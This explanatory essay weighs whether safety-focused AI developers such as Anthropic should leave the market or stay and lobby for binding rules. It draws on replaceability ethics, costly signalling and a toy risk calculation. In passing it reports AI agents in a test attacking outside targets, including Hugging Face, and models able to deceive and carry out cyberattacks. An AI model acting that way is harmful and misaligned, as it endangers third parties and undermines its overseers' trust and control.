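# Should safety-focused AI developers withdraw from the market or lobby for rules?

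## What withdrawal and lobbying mean for an AI developer

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on how fast the industry should develop AI. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought it possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the essay he also proposed principles for AI legislation and announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model.

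A safety-focused developer builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time they are made, and gives reducing their dangers as a main reason for existing. Anthropic is the most discussed example. Critics argue that someone who thinks a product could cause a catastrophe should stop making it, or at least give up some customers, products and speed. Amodei and other defenders reply that a company outside the market has little influence on its rivals, whereas a successful one can help win rules that bind them all. The two sides disagree about whether withdrawing or lobbying does more to reduce the danger, and whether either gives outsiders reason to believe that a company means what it says about safety.

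Colleagues who agree that the danger is high can still disagree about what to do. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and its rival OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed with him about the danger, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He also thought that Anthropic was trying its best. The company carries on even though a senior employee holds these views, so Amodei's condition for stopping is a demanding one.

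### The companies, their investors and their critics

A group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 out of concern that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic earns most of its money from Claude. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amazon holds nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Microsoft committed $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

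These shareholders cannot simply order the company to put profit first, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, shows that they control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, a decision to stop would rest largely with the founders.

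OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019, which has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit since October 2025. At the time of that change, Microsoft held 27% (Fortune, 2025) and the nonprofit about 26% (Neowin, *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*). Later funding rounds changed those shares. Amazon invested $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each, in the funding announced in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Sequoia joined another round in November (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion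 in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, doesn't need outside investors because Google's parent company, Alphabet, funds it. Safe Superintelligence is much smaller, and its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it with two partners in 2024, planning to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. So a company can stay out of the product market and still aim at the frontier.

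Competing AI developers also share investors. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google owns part of Anthropic, a direct competitor to its own AI laboratory.

Some campaigners want frontier development to stop altogether. PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in 2023, asks governments for a treaty against training the most powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, argues for an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. Other critics doubt the warnings themselves. Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that reactions to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, published in September 2026, ranged from demands to stop the technology entirely to the view that he was marketing the coming share offering.

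### Degrees of restraint

Amodei did not specify what Anthropic would stop doing. Restraint means giving up a product, customer, release or training run for the sake of safety while staying in business. Withdrawal means leaving a market, or ceasing to develop frontier models altogether. Between the mildest act and the most drastic lie at least six steps:

1. Declining a customer. The company refuses one buyer, or one use, and goes on selling the same model to everybody else. The buyer may find another supplier.
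2. Leaving a market. The company stops serving a whole country, industry or product line. It loses more revenue, but its research can go on exactly as before.
3. Withholding a model. The company trains a model and then keeps it from the public, or lets only selected users have it. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic held back the first Claude for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. A withheld model can still speed up the developer's own research. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it applies a frontier model to improving later ones, which Lotz described in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), addresses that internal use.
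4. Delaying training. The company postpones pretraining, the first and most computationally expensive stage of making a large model. This slows the growth of capability itself, while existing products stay on sale. Anthropic's postponement from November 2026 to at least January belongs here.
5. Ceasing frontier work. The company builds no more capable models, though it may sell its old ones or study the safety of other people's. Its income would probably not last, since American AI companies are, by Amodei's reckoning in WPXI's report, rarely more than a few months apart.
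6. Closing the company. Sales and research both end. Staff, computing capacity and perhaps the trained models pass to someone else, unless the owners take care to prevent it.

How much any of this reduces danger depends heavily on replaceability, the degree to which competitors would do the work that a departing company gives up. If a rival serves the refused customer within a week with an equally capable model, the refusal changes little beyond who supplies the customer. It may still have value as a costly signal, an act that persuades because an insincere actor would be unlikely to make the sacrifice. TIME found that many people concerned with AI safety saw the decision to withhold Claude in 2022 as such a signal and gave Amodei's later warnings more credit because of it.

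A company can take any of the six steps alone, or promise to take it only if its rivals do the same. In October 2026 Mowshowitz took Anthropic's filing to mean that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The delay Anthropic announced five weeks later went further, because it did not depend on rivals doing the same. The steps also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. A customer knows when a supplier has refused it, but outsiders can hardly detect a postponed training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complains mainly that the only evidence of the original date is in Anthropic's own documents, and that only Anthropic will judge when the safety work is good enough for training to begin.

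Critics ask for different steps, and treating their demands as the same causes much confusion. As The Indian Express recalled in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, a 2023 open letter called on all laboratories to wait at least six months before training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want frontier work to stop, but chiefly through governments and for every company at once. Others say that Anthropic in particular should shut down or should never have started. Their claim is about one firm acting alone, so replaceability matters much more to it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected on other grounds, arguing that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that its pursuit of superintelligence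 leads others to race. Someone could accept that case for stricter standards and less speed without wanting the company to close.

The defence can also blur the difference between steps. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Even if he is right, that does not settle whether Anthropic should refuse a given customer, leave a given market or hold a model back for another three months. He concedes this in his own proposals. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training, and by the end of November his company was delaying training.

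### Forms of political engagement

The other option is to seek rules that apply to everybody. In the United States, a company and the people connected to it can do this in several ways. The legal limits differ for each, and the amount of disclosure varies widely.

Direct lobbying means contacting legislators, their staff or senior officials about laws and policy. Companies may spend unlimited amounts on it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs its own lobbyists must register with Congress once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying (as of 2025). It must then report each quarter roughly how much it spent, which issues and bills it worked on, and which chambers and agencies it contacted. It does not have to say whether it supported or opposed a bill, so two companies with opposite aims can file nearly identical reports. States keep separate registers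 for their own legislatures, which are important because states have so far led AI regulation, as Lotz noted.

Companies also help draft bills by sending legislators proposed text or amendments, which a legislator with no technical staff may welcome. No federal rule requires either side to publish the text, so the public usually learns of it from letters a company releases, from the bill's sponsor, or from a leak. One worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public. A large developer might favour a testing requirement that it can easily afford but a small competitor cannot. Another thing to check in a draft is preemption, by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A company can support a federal safety law sincerely, or because it would override stricter state laws. Amodei's position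 in November was that a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas.

A company can instead pay others to do the persuading. A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as elections are not its primary activity. It usually does not have to name its donors. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, including money from corporations, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4) group, the report may list the group and not the people who funded it.

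Executives, employees and investors can also give their own money. A corporation may not contribute to a federal candidate from its treasury, but it may sponsor a committee that collects voluntary gifts from its staff. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and any amount to a super PAC. Public filings list the employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so news reports sometimes credit a company with money its employees gave. An investor's gift is even less connected to the company, especially when the investor has stakes in several rival developers.

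### Combining the two, and the evidence on each

A company can both hold back its own development and lobby for rules, as Anthropic did on 30 November when it delayed a training run and called for legislation. Amodei regards the two as parts of one strategy, which he calls the "race to the top". He hopes that one company's safety practices will push rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he described this strategy as a middle way between not building AI and building it too fast. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable, is an attempt at this. According to TIME, Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would later write something like it into law, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind went on to publish similar policies.

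A company might not be able to combine lobbying with the more drastic kind of withdrawal, which is to stop frontier work altogether. Defenders of staying often claim that governments and rivals listen only to a leading developer. If so, a company that stopped frontier work would lose its influence over the rules along with its revenue. It would lose much less influence if governments and rivals also listen to former developers and independent experts.

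A company may also stay in the market and warn of danger while lobbying against binding rules. Axios reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of a long history of doing this, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. His complaint is about how companies use their place in the market, and leaving the market is only one possible remedy for it.

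Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Arguments can show what follows from a given view of the risk and of replaceability, but not that the view is correct. Cases in which developers refused customers or held back models show what rivals, buyers and governments did next, though there have not been many. Legislative records can be used to compare what a company asked for with what a bill contained before and after, but they seldom prove that the company caused the change. Spending reports show who paid, where the law requires disclosure, and election results show which candidates won, but neither can isolate the effect of the money. Public statements are dated, so anyone can compare them with later conduct. Polls measure what people say they want from AI companies, while boycotts, cancellations and downloads show what some people did when it took a little effort or money.

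## The case that a developer who fears its product should stop or hold back

In June 2026, Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, called for any one frontier developer to close in *A frontier AI company should shut down* (Dickens 2026). He wanted the company to announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that it did not know how to make the technology safe, and that it did not want to be responsible for the result. He was mainly interested in how the announcement would affect everyone else. People also argue that a company that believed its own warnings would stop, that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on others, and that each strong competitor makes the rest go faster. These arguments rest on different premises, so someone could reject any one of them and still accept the others.

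### What the warning commits a company to

The consistency argument is that people who believed a product had, say, a one in ten chance of killing everyone would not build it, so the leaders of companies that do build it do not believe what they say. One reader who commented on *A frontier AI company should shut down* concluded that the companies must be lying, because closing is the obvious step for a frightened company and none has taken it. Other critics make the milder charge of recklessness, since an engineer who thought a bridge had a one in ten chance of collapsing would not open it to traffic.

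The argument holds only if the world would be safer if the company stopped. A developer might believe that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if his company is first to build artificial general intelligence and 30% if a rival is, and so see stopping as the reckless choice. The gap between these hypothetical figures overstates the benefit of continuing, since his company may not get there first and may speed up everyone else by trying. Still, the example shows that a person can believe the warning and continue.

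If a developer builds a dangerous technology only because others would, it should want everyone stopped, itself included, and should say so often. The companies have gone part of the way. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced an open letter whose signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", and that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That is well short of asking governments to stop them. In November, Amodei's view was that a pause would be undesirable as well as infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he races only because he must. It is more consistent with thinking that AI is worth building at something like the present level of risk. If he sincerely thinks so, his warning is milder than many listeners take it to be.

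So the consistency argument is weak evidence that a company is lying, but it is more useful for finding out what the company believes. Some developers say they would shut down under some circumstances, but not yet. Dickens asks them what those circumstances are, how anyone would know they had arrived, and why outsiders should expect the company to follow through. Amodei's promise to stop if he ever came to think safe AI was impossible answers only the first question, and in very general terms.

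### Risks to people who never agreed to them

Some critics would object to comparing 15% with 30% even if both numbers were right. They hold that it is wrong to build something you think could well kill other people, most of whom are not customers or shareholders and never agreed to the risk. In their view, this is true even if somebody else is about to build it, just as you may not join several gangs in trying to murder your neighbour, even if you are less likely than they are to kill him.

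People who work on AI safety have argued over this analogy at length. Defenders of a strategy like Anthropic's point out that a murder victim lives if the murderer refrains, whereas humanity may face the same danger whether or not one laboratory refrains. They compare the laboratory instead to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Critics answer that surgeons need consent, and that operating on an unwilling patient would be a crime however good the odds were. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about consent. A doctor has to guess the wishes of an unconscious patient, but a company can ask humanity's governments.

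One critic conceded that a company's conduct might be morally murky rather than clearly wrong if it loudly told everyone it was building a possible doomsday machine, urged governments to shut down the whole industry, itself included, and spent serious money lobbying for that. If governments then did nothing, the company would have something a little like consent. His opponent thought this was a reasonable standard for Anthropic but doubted that government inaction reflects what informed citizens want.

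Why follow a rule here and not weigh up each case? Most of the reasons that critics give are ones a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, could accept. People predict results badly, especially when their money and status depend on the answer, and those who allow themselves exceptions for emergencies tend to find a lot of emergencies. An AI executive who estimates how much safer the world is with his company in it is about the least neutral judge available. The defenders' best answer is that people developed such rules in ordinary life, where refraining usually leaves everyone safe, and that the rules may not carry over to a danger which persists whatever one does. Nuclear weapons are the awkward example. A country that scraps its arsenal alone no longer threatens anyone, but it may leave its people at the mercy of countries that keep theirs, and few think it obliged to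 do that. (The critic, when pressed, said that if nuclear war were a serious threat to human survival, unilateral disarmament might well be the ethical course.)

*Principles for the AGI Race* includes an intermediate position, a rule against imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, for someone confident of not having made a tenfold error. One commenter thought that a tenfold margin would cripple many developers, although he allowed that a crippling rule could still be the right one. A margin is attractive because it leaves room for self-serving mistakes without forbidding everything that carries risk.

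Under each of these rules, every frontier developer is as much in the wrong as Anthropic. The rules also give a much stronger reason against training new models than against selling old ones, whose dangers people understand better.

### What a strong competitor adds to the race

A company might breach the moral limit even if its work changed nothing. Critics who care more about results argue that a strong competitor makes the others hurry. It hires scarce researchers, buys chips, and demonstrates ideas that rivals copy. When it wins their customers, they respond by releasing sooner. They say this leaves safety researchers and governments with less time.

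Some critics inside the AI safety movement think Anthropic's founders were moderately accelerating AI before the company existed. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more size, data and computing power. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that researchers then considered a model trained on a few dozen chips large, and that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. By her account, he argued that OpenAI should build big models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and Amodei's group left to start a competitor.

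Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. That year it released a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, about three times as much as ChatGPT, and in October 2024 it was early to release a model that operates a computer by itself. Critics object that Anthropic was competing on capability at all, even though these advances were modest and it may have been less reckless than OpenAI.

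Hao concluded that no other company or investor, including Google, put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT had shown them a market. If she is right, the founders' early work may have brought the race forward by years, and they cannot say that someone else was about to do the same. But Anthropic might not slow the race by stopping now. Hardly anyone was building language models on that scale in 2020, whereas Amodei reckons that the leading American companies are now rarely more than a few months apart. The race argument therefore counts more against the decision to found Anthropic than against the decision to keep it going.

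The critics reply that leaders still matter more than followers. Their example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Many researchers had been experimenting with similar methods, but rivals committed serious resources only after OpenAI showed that they worked. If that is typical, a company that matched its competitors' models but never surpassed them would add far less to the race than one that led it, which is an argument for holding back more than for closing.

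Two other objections to stopping deserve some weight. The first is that if AI companies stopped training larger models while chipmakers kept improving their chips, whoever started again could leap ahead suddenly. People at OpenAI called this a "hardware overhang" and used it in the early years to justify scaling quickly. But chipmakers expand largely because AI companies buy from them, so slower scaling would also mean fewer chips. The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that if the company that listens most to its critics leaves, the remaining companies will on average listen less.

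### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Much of the case against stopping depends on replaceability, the claim that somebody else would do the work anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", cited here in its authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). He starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses it. Most people do not take this defence very seriously, because hired killers and torturers could usually offer it too. Glover nonetheless thinks that anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it very difficult to refute.

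Glover distinguishes the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. Troubled by this, on their next raid each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, so each bandit believes he has done no harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when a harm grows by degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. An AI company therefore can't excuse its share of the acceleration by pointing to the size of the industry. The principle doesn't answer the weapons scientist's excuse, however, because his replacement would supply the whole contribution that he withheld.

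Glover answers the scientist by looking at side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research instead, which the other applicants might never have looked for. He makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He also avoids a job that might oblige him to deceive people constantly or to despise himself. Glover thinks such effects are usually a very good reason to refuse, but not always a decisive one. He contrasts an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice, with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could matter enormously. A leading AI company is much more like Russell, because it is famous and its owners have other ways to make a living.

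Glover also describes spirals, such as when people desert a currency and others lose confidence and desert it too. Restraint might spread in this way if engineers elsewhere began to ask why they were staying and a second company found it easier to slow down. Or cautious people might leave and those who remain might grow bolder. Glover warns that one can seldom tell in advance where a spiral will begin or how fast it will spread, and this is true of AI.

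The AI version of the excuse goes further than the scientist's. He claimed that taking the job made no difference, whereas Amodei and other defenders claim that they make things better by taking part, because whoever took their place would be less careful.

One reply is that competitors would only partly replace a company that closed. They could quickly buy its chips and serve its customers, but some of its researchers would retire, turn to safety work or refuse to join a rival. A reader of *A frontier AI company should shut down* expected most of the benefit to come from researchers who stopped advancing capabilities. Critics add that the biggest advances have often come from a few people with an unpopular idea, and that others may not be close to having the same idea.

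Rivals would also need time to replace the work of a developer that stopped. If that took a year, everyone else would gain a year, which would be very valuable, but only if governments and safety researchers used it. Some critics guess that AI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. The delay would be much shorter if only one company left.

On non-consequentialist views, a developer has no excuse for building a harmful product even if a competitor would immediately and fully replace it. Glover names this position after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover is not persuaded. He takes up a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to release nineteen if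 a passing foreigner shoots the other one. Williams thought it was at least not obvious that the foreigner should, because someone who treats his deepest moral feelings as just unpleasant sensations loses his integrity. Glover answers that by refusing, the foreigner would put his own clean hands ahead of other people's lives. We can admire a man who cannot bring himself to fire and still think he chose wrongly.

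Someone who agrees with Glover about the captives might still doubt that the case resembles an AI company's. The foreigner knows what will happen whether he accepts or refuses, while the company has to guess and makes money from one of the answers. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on Glover's paper, warns that if people generally believed that acts which make no difference are permissible, they would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it made no difference.

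### How a closure might persuade people

Dickens thinks a company's departure could matter even if a rival took over its work, because the shock of the departure would remain. He finds it hard to imagine policymakers ignoring a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that declares its own product horribly dangerous and shuts down. Other developers say they might prefer to slow down if their rivals did too, and they could take the closure as a sign that coordination was possible. Dickens cites earlier versions of the idea in Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), an essay on what a responsible developer should do, and in a 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer niplav. Still, he thinks one closure would probably not bring about a general slowdown or sensible laws, and he sees minimal chance of any company taking his advice.

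A closure could persuade people whom years of warnings have not. The usual explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 modelled how employers learn about job applicants. Suppose some workers produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not raise productivity in this model, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

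Getting the education therefore raises anybody's wage by 1. It costs the less productive worker y*, so they won't get it if y* is more than 1. It costs the more productive worker y*/2, so they will get it as long as y* is less than 2. If employers set y* anywhere between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and employers are right to pay them more. The expensive signal is credible here only because it costs more to fake than to send honestly.

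A cynical company can warn about AI about as easily as a frightened one, and the warning may even advertise how powerful its product is. Closing the company affects cynical and frightened owners differently. Suppose the company is worth W to its owners. Cynical owners who close it lose W. Owners who believe that the company makes a catastrophe more likely also lose W, but they remove a danger to themselves and everyone they know, and they value removing it at D. Their net loss is W − D, so they would rather close if D is larger than W. An outsider who sees a thriving company shut itself down for this stated reason can infer that its owners probably meant it.

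Although closing would be good evidence that a company's owners sincerely fear AI, staying open is poor evidence that they don't. Owners who fear AI but think their company makes it safer have no reason to close either, so an outsider can't tell them from the cynics.

The signal also fails if people think the company had little to lose. Several readers of *A frontier AI company should shut down* expected the public to say the company was making excuses because it could not win the race. People would naturally react that way to a small or struggling developer, and if a European or Chinese one closed, Americans might blame regulation. Others worried that closing during Anthropic's conflict with the White House would look like surrender. November's record share offering makes it less plausible that Anthropic would close for commercial reasons. But competitors could exploit a closure even if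 everyone understood its message. One reader imagined a rival chief executive announcing the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had closed, that his own company had a better safety technique, and that this was the time to invest.

Spence's employers have another advantage over governments, because they hire many workers, see how the educated ones turn out, and adjust. A company can close only once, and there is little to compare it with. When one reader asked whether any tobacco company had shut after people learned that smoking kills, another said he could find no example. The nearest case he found was Patagonia, the clothing company, whose owners gave 98% of its shares, all non-voting, to a nonprofit that pays for climate work in 2022. Patagonia kept selling clothes. A company that closed would also no longer exist to correct the public if it misread the closure. OpenAI's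 board explained so little when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 that it was never clear to outsiders how much safety concerns contributed to the decision.

The timing of a closure therefore matters. One commenter thought that a closure would have a large effect only alongside other visceral signs of danger, which is a reason to wait, but a company could wait forever. Dickens's demand for conditions stated in advance is one remedy. Another reader suggested that a company preparing to sell shares should first make sure that it could still shut down. Anthropic's founders kept a majority of votes, which helps with this. Smaller sacrifices are weaker signals, but a company can repeat and explain them, and increase them if nobody listens.

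### A rough calculation

For people who judge by results, a simple inequality shows how these considerations trade off against each other. Three of its terms, s, b and v, are fractions of the total risk from AI. Withdrawal lowers the risk if

s(1 − r) + qb > v

where s is the firm's share of the risk and r is the part of that share which rivals replace. The first term, s(1 − r), is thus the risk that really disappears along with the firm. In the second term, q is the added chance of a binding rule and b is the risk which that rule would remove. On the other side, v is the risk that the firm removes by staying, through its safety research, its example to others and the political influence that defenders say only a leading developer has.

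To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a firm accounts for a quarter of the risk (s = 0.25) and rivals would replace four-fifths of its contribution (r = 0.8). Suppose also that its closure would raise the chance of a rule by five percentage points (q = 0.05), and that the rule would remove half of the risk (b = 0.5). The left side is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.075, so the firm should withdraw unless staying would remove more than 7.5% of all AI risk. If rivals would replace everything, the first term is zero and the threshold falls to 2.5%.

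| Input changed, with the others as above | Left side |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 |
| r = 0.5 (rivals replace half) | 0.150 |
| r = 1 (rivals replace everything) | 0.025 |
| r = 1.2 (replacements are more dangerous) | −0.025 |
| q = 0 (no effect on the law) | 0.050 |
| q = 0.2 (large effect on the law) | 0.150 |

If less careful companies take over the work, r can exceed 1, and withdrawal may then raise the risk even if the firm does no good by staying. A defender who raises r for this reason should not also include the firm's greater care in v, because that would count the same benefit twice.

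The dispute depends mostly on r, q and v. Dickens puts v low because he thinks that the companies' safety research does little about the risk of an AI takeover, that much of the important research doesn't need frontier models, and that researchers could study existing models or arrange access to other companies' latest ones. He is more hopeful about q. Defenders put r close to 1 or above it, and v high. If v is 0.05 and r is 0.8, any increase in the chance of a rule is enough to favour withdrawal. If r is 1 instead, the closure would have to raise that chance by more than ten percentage points.

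Cases in which developers refused customers or delayed models give some evidence about r, but there is almost none about q. r also depends on what happens to a closed company's technology. One reader expected the US government to demand the chips, the research and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) on national security grounds and pass them to whoever had the best political connections, which would push r towards 1. Another reader thought the chance of this was about even. The answer is no clearer for a larger company, because the fame that would make its closure shocking also gives it whatever influence it has by staying.

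Someone who accepts the moral limit would use these figures differently. If the limit is absolute, v is irrelevant. If the margin is tenfold and only safety benefits count, the firm has to remove ten times the risk it adds. In the first example it adds 0.05 after replacement, so it would have to remove half of all AI risk by staying. If replacement doesn't excuse the firm, the full 0.25 counts, and even eliminating all AI risk would not be enough.

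The balance also changes if the firm stops short of closing. Readers of *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggested that a developer could keep serving its present models but train nothing more capable, or could declare its current series the last to involve new pretraining. Dickens's own alternative was to spend the entire budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out. Any of these would shock people less than a closure, so q would be smaller, but the company would keep its researchers for a while and perhaps some standing with governments. However, the reader who proposed an end to pretraining worried that a company might then rely more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which he suspected of encouraging more alarming behaviour. A company could at least reverse such a step if its guesses about r, q and v proved wrong.

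## The case for staying in the market and lobbying for rules

Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in four essays and a long social media post during 2026. His argument is roughly that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and that authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in democracies stopped. In his view, a company at the frontier has technical evidence that outsiders lack, officials listen to it, and rivals copy what works for it. He concludes that it can reduce the danger more by staying and pressing for rules that bind everyone than by leaving.

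### Why Amodei thinks stopping would fail

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power. If one company held back, he wrote, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian states to keep going, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, suggested that a country only three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

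He did see one realistic way to slow down slightly. If democracies denied China advanced chips and the machines that make them, they would gain a lead of perhaps a few years, which they could spend on building AI more carefully. He doubted that the lead could last longer, because China would eventually make its own chips. A common legal framework would restrain companies within the democracies. On his account, both measures are necessary, because careful companies would lose to China without the export controls, and companies would use up the lead racing one another without the rules.

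Amodei's argument depends heavily on the claim that no authoritarian state would agree to stop, but he gives little evidence for it. In the same essay he warns against trusting neat arguments from first principles, such as the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Critics replied that his pessimism about treaties is an argument of the same kind. Frontier training needs huge numbers of chips in large data centres. Inspectors could in principle count those chips, although a government might spread its training over many hidden sites. No American government has publicly offered China a mutual halt, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

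Amodei's view of what is feasible changed within the year. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had ruled out doing very much because others would go ahead regardless. In September Amodei wrote that companies must slow down and that democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face.

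He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because developers would have had little use for the extra time. Trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of that period, he said, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This explains his change of mind reasonably well. But he went from considering a slowdown untenable to considering it necessary in eight months, so his present confidence that stopping is infeasible should also be treated with some caution.

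### A seat at the table

OpenAI argued for staying at the frontier in its 2018 charter, three years before Anthropic was founded. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affected society, and that advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. It also made a limited promise to withdraw, saying it would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

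Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has put more emphasis on new institutions. In a 2023 interview with the Guardian, he proposed starting with an international panel like the one on climate change, followed by a shared safety research laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and perhaps one day inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. His plan needs the leading companies to cooperate, but it doesn't need the company in the lead to be particularly careful.

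The best evidence that staying in the market gives a developer influence over the rules comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. In April 2026 the company disclosed that Mythos, which it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Amodei thought Mythos had made policymakers unusually willing to act. Only a developer could have shown officials such a model, though a think tank could have predicted one. However, Anthropic had to build a dangerous model to demonstrate the danger, and a rival might have given the same demonstration some months later.

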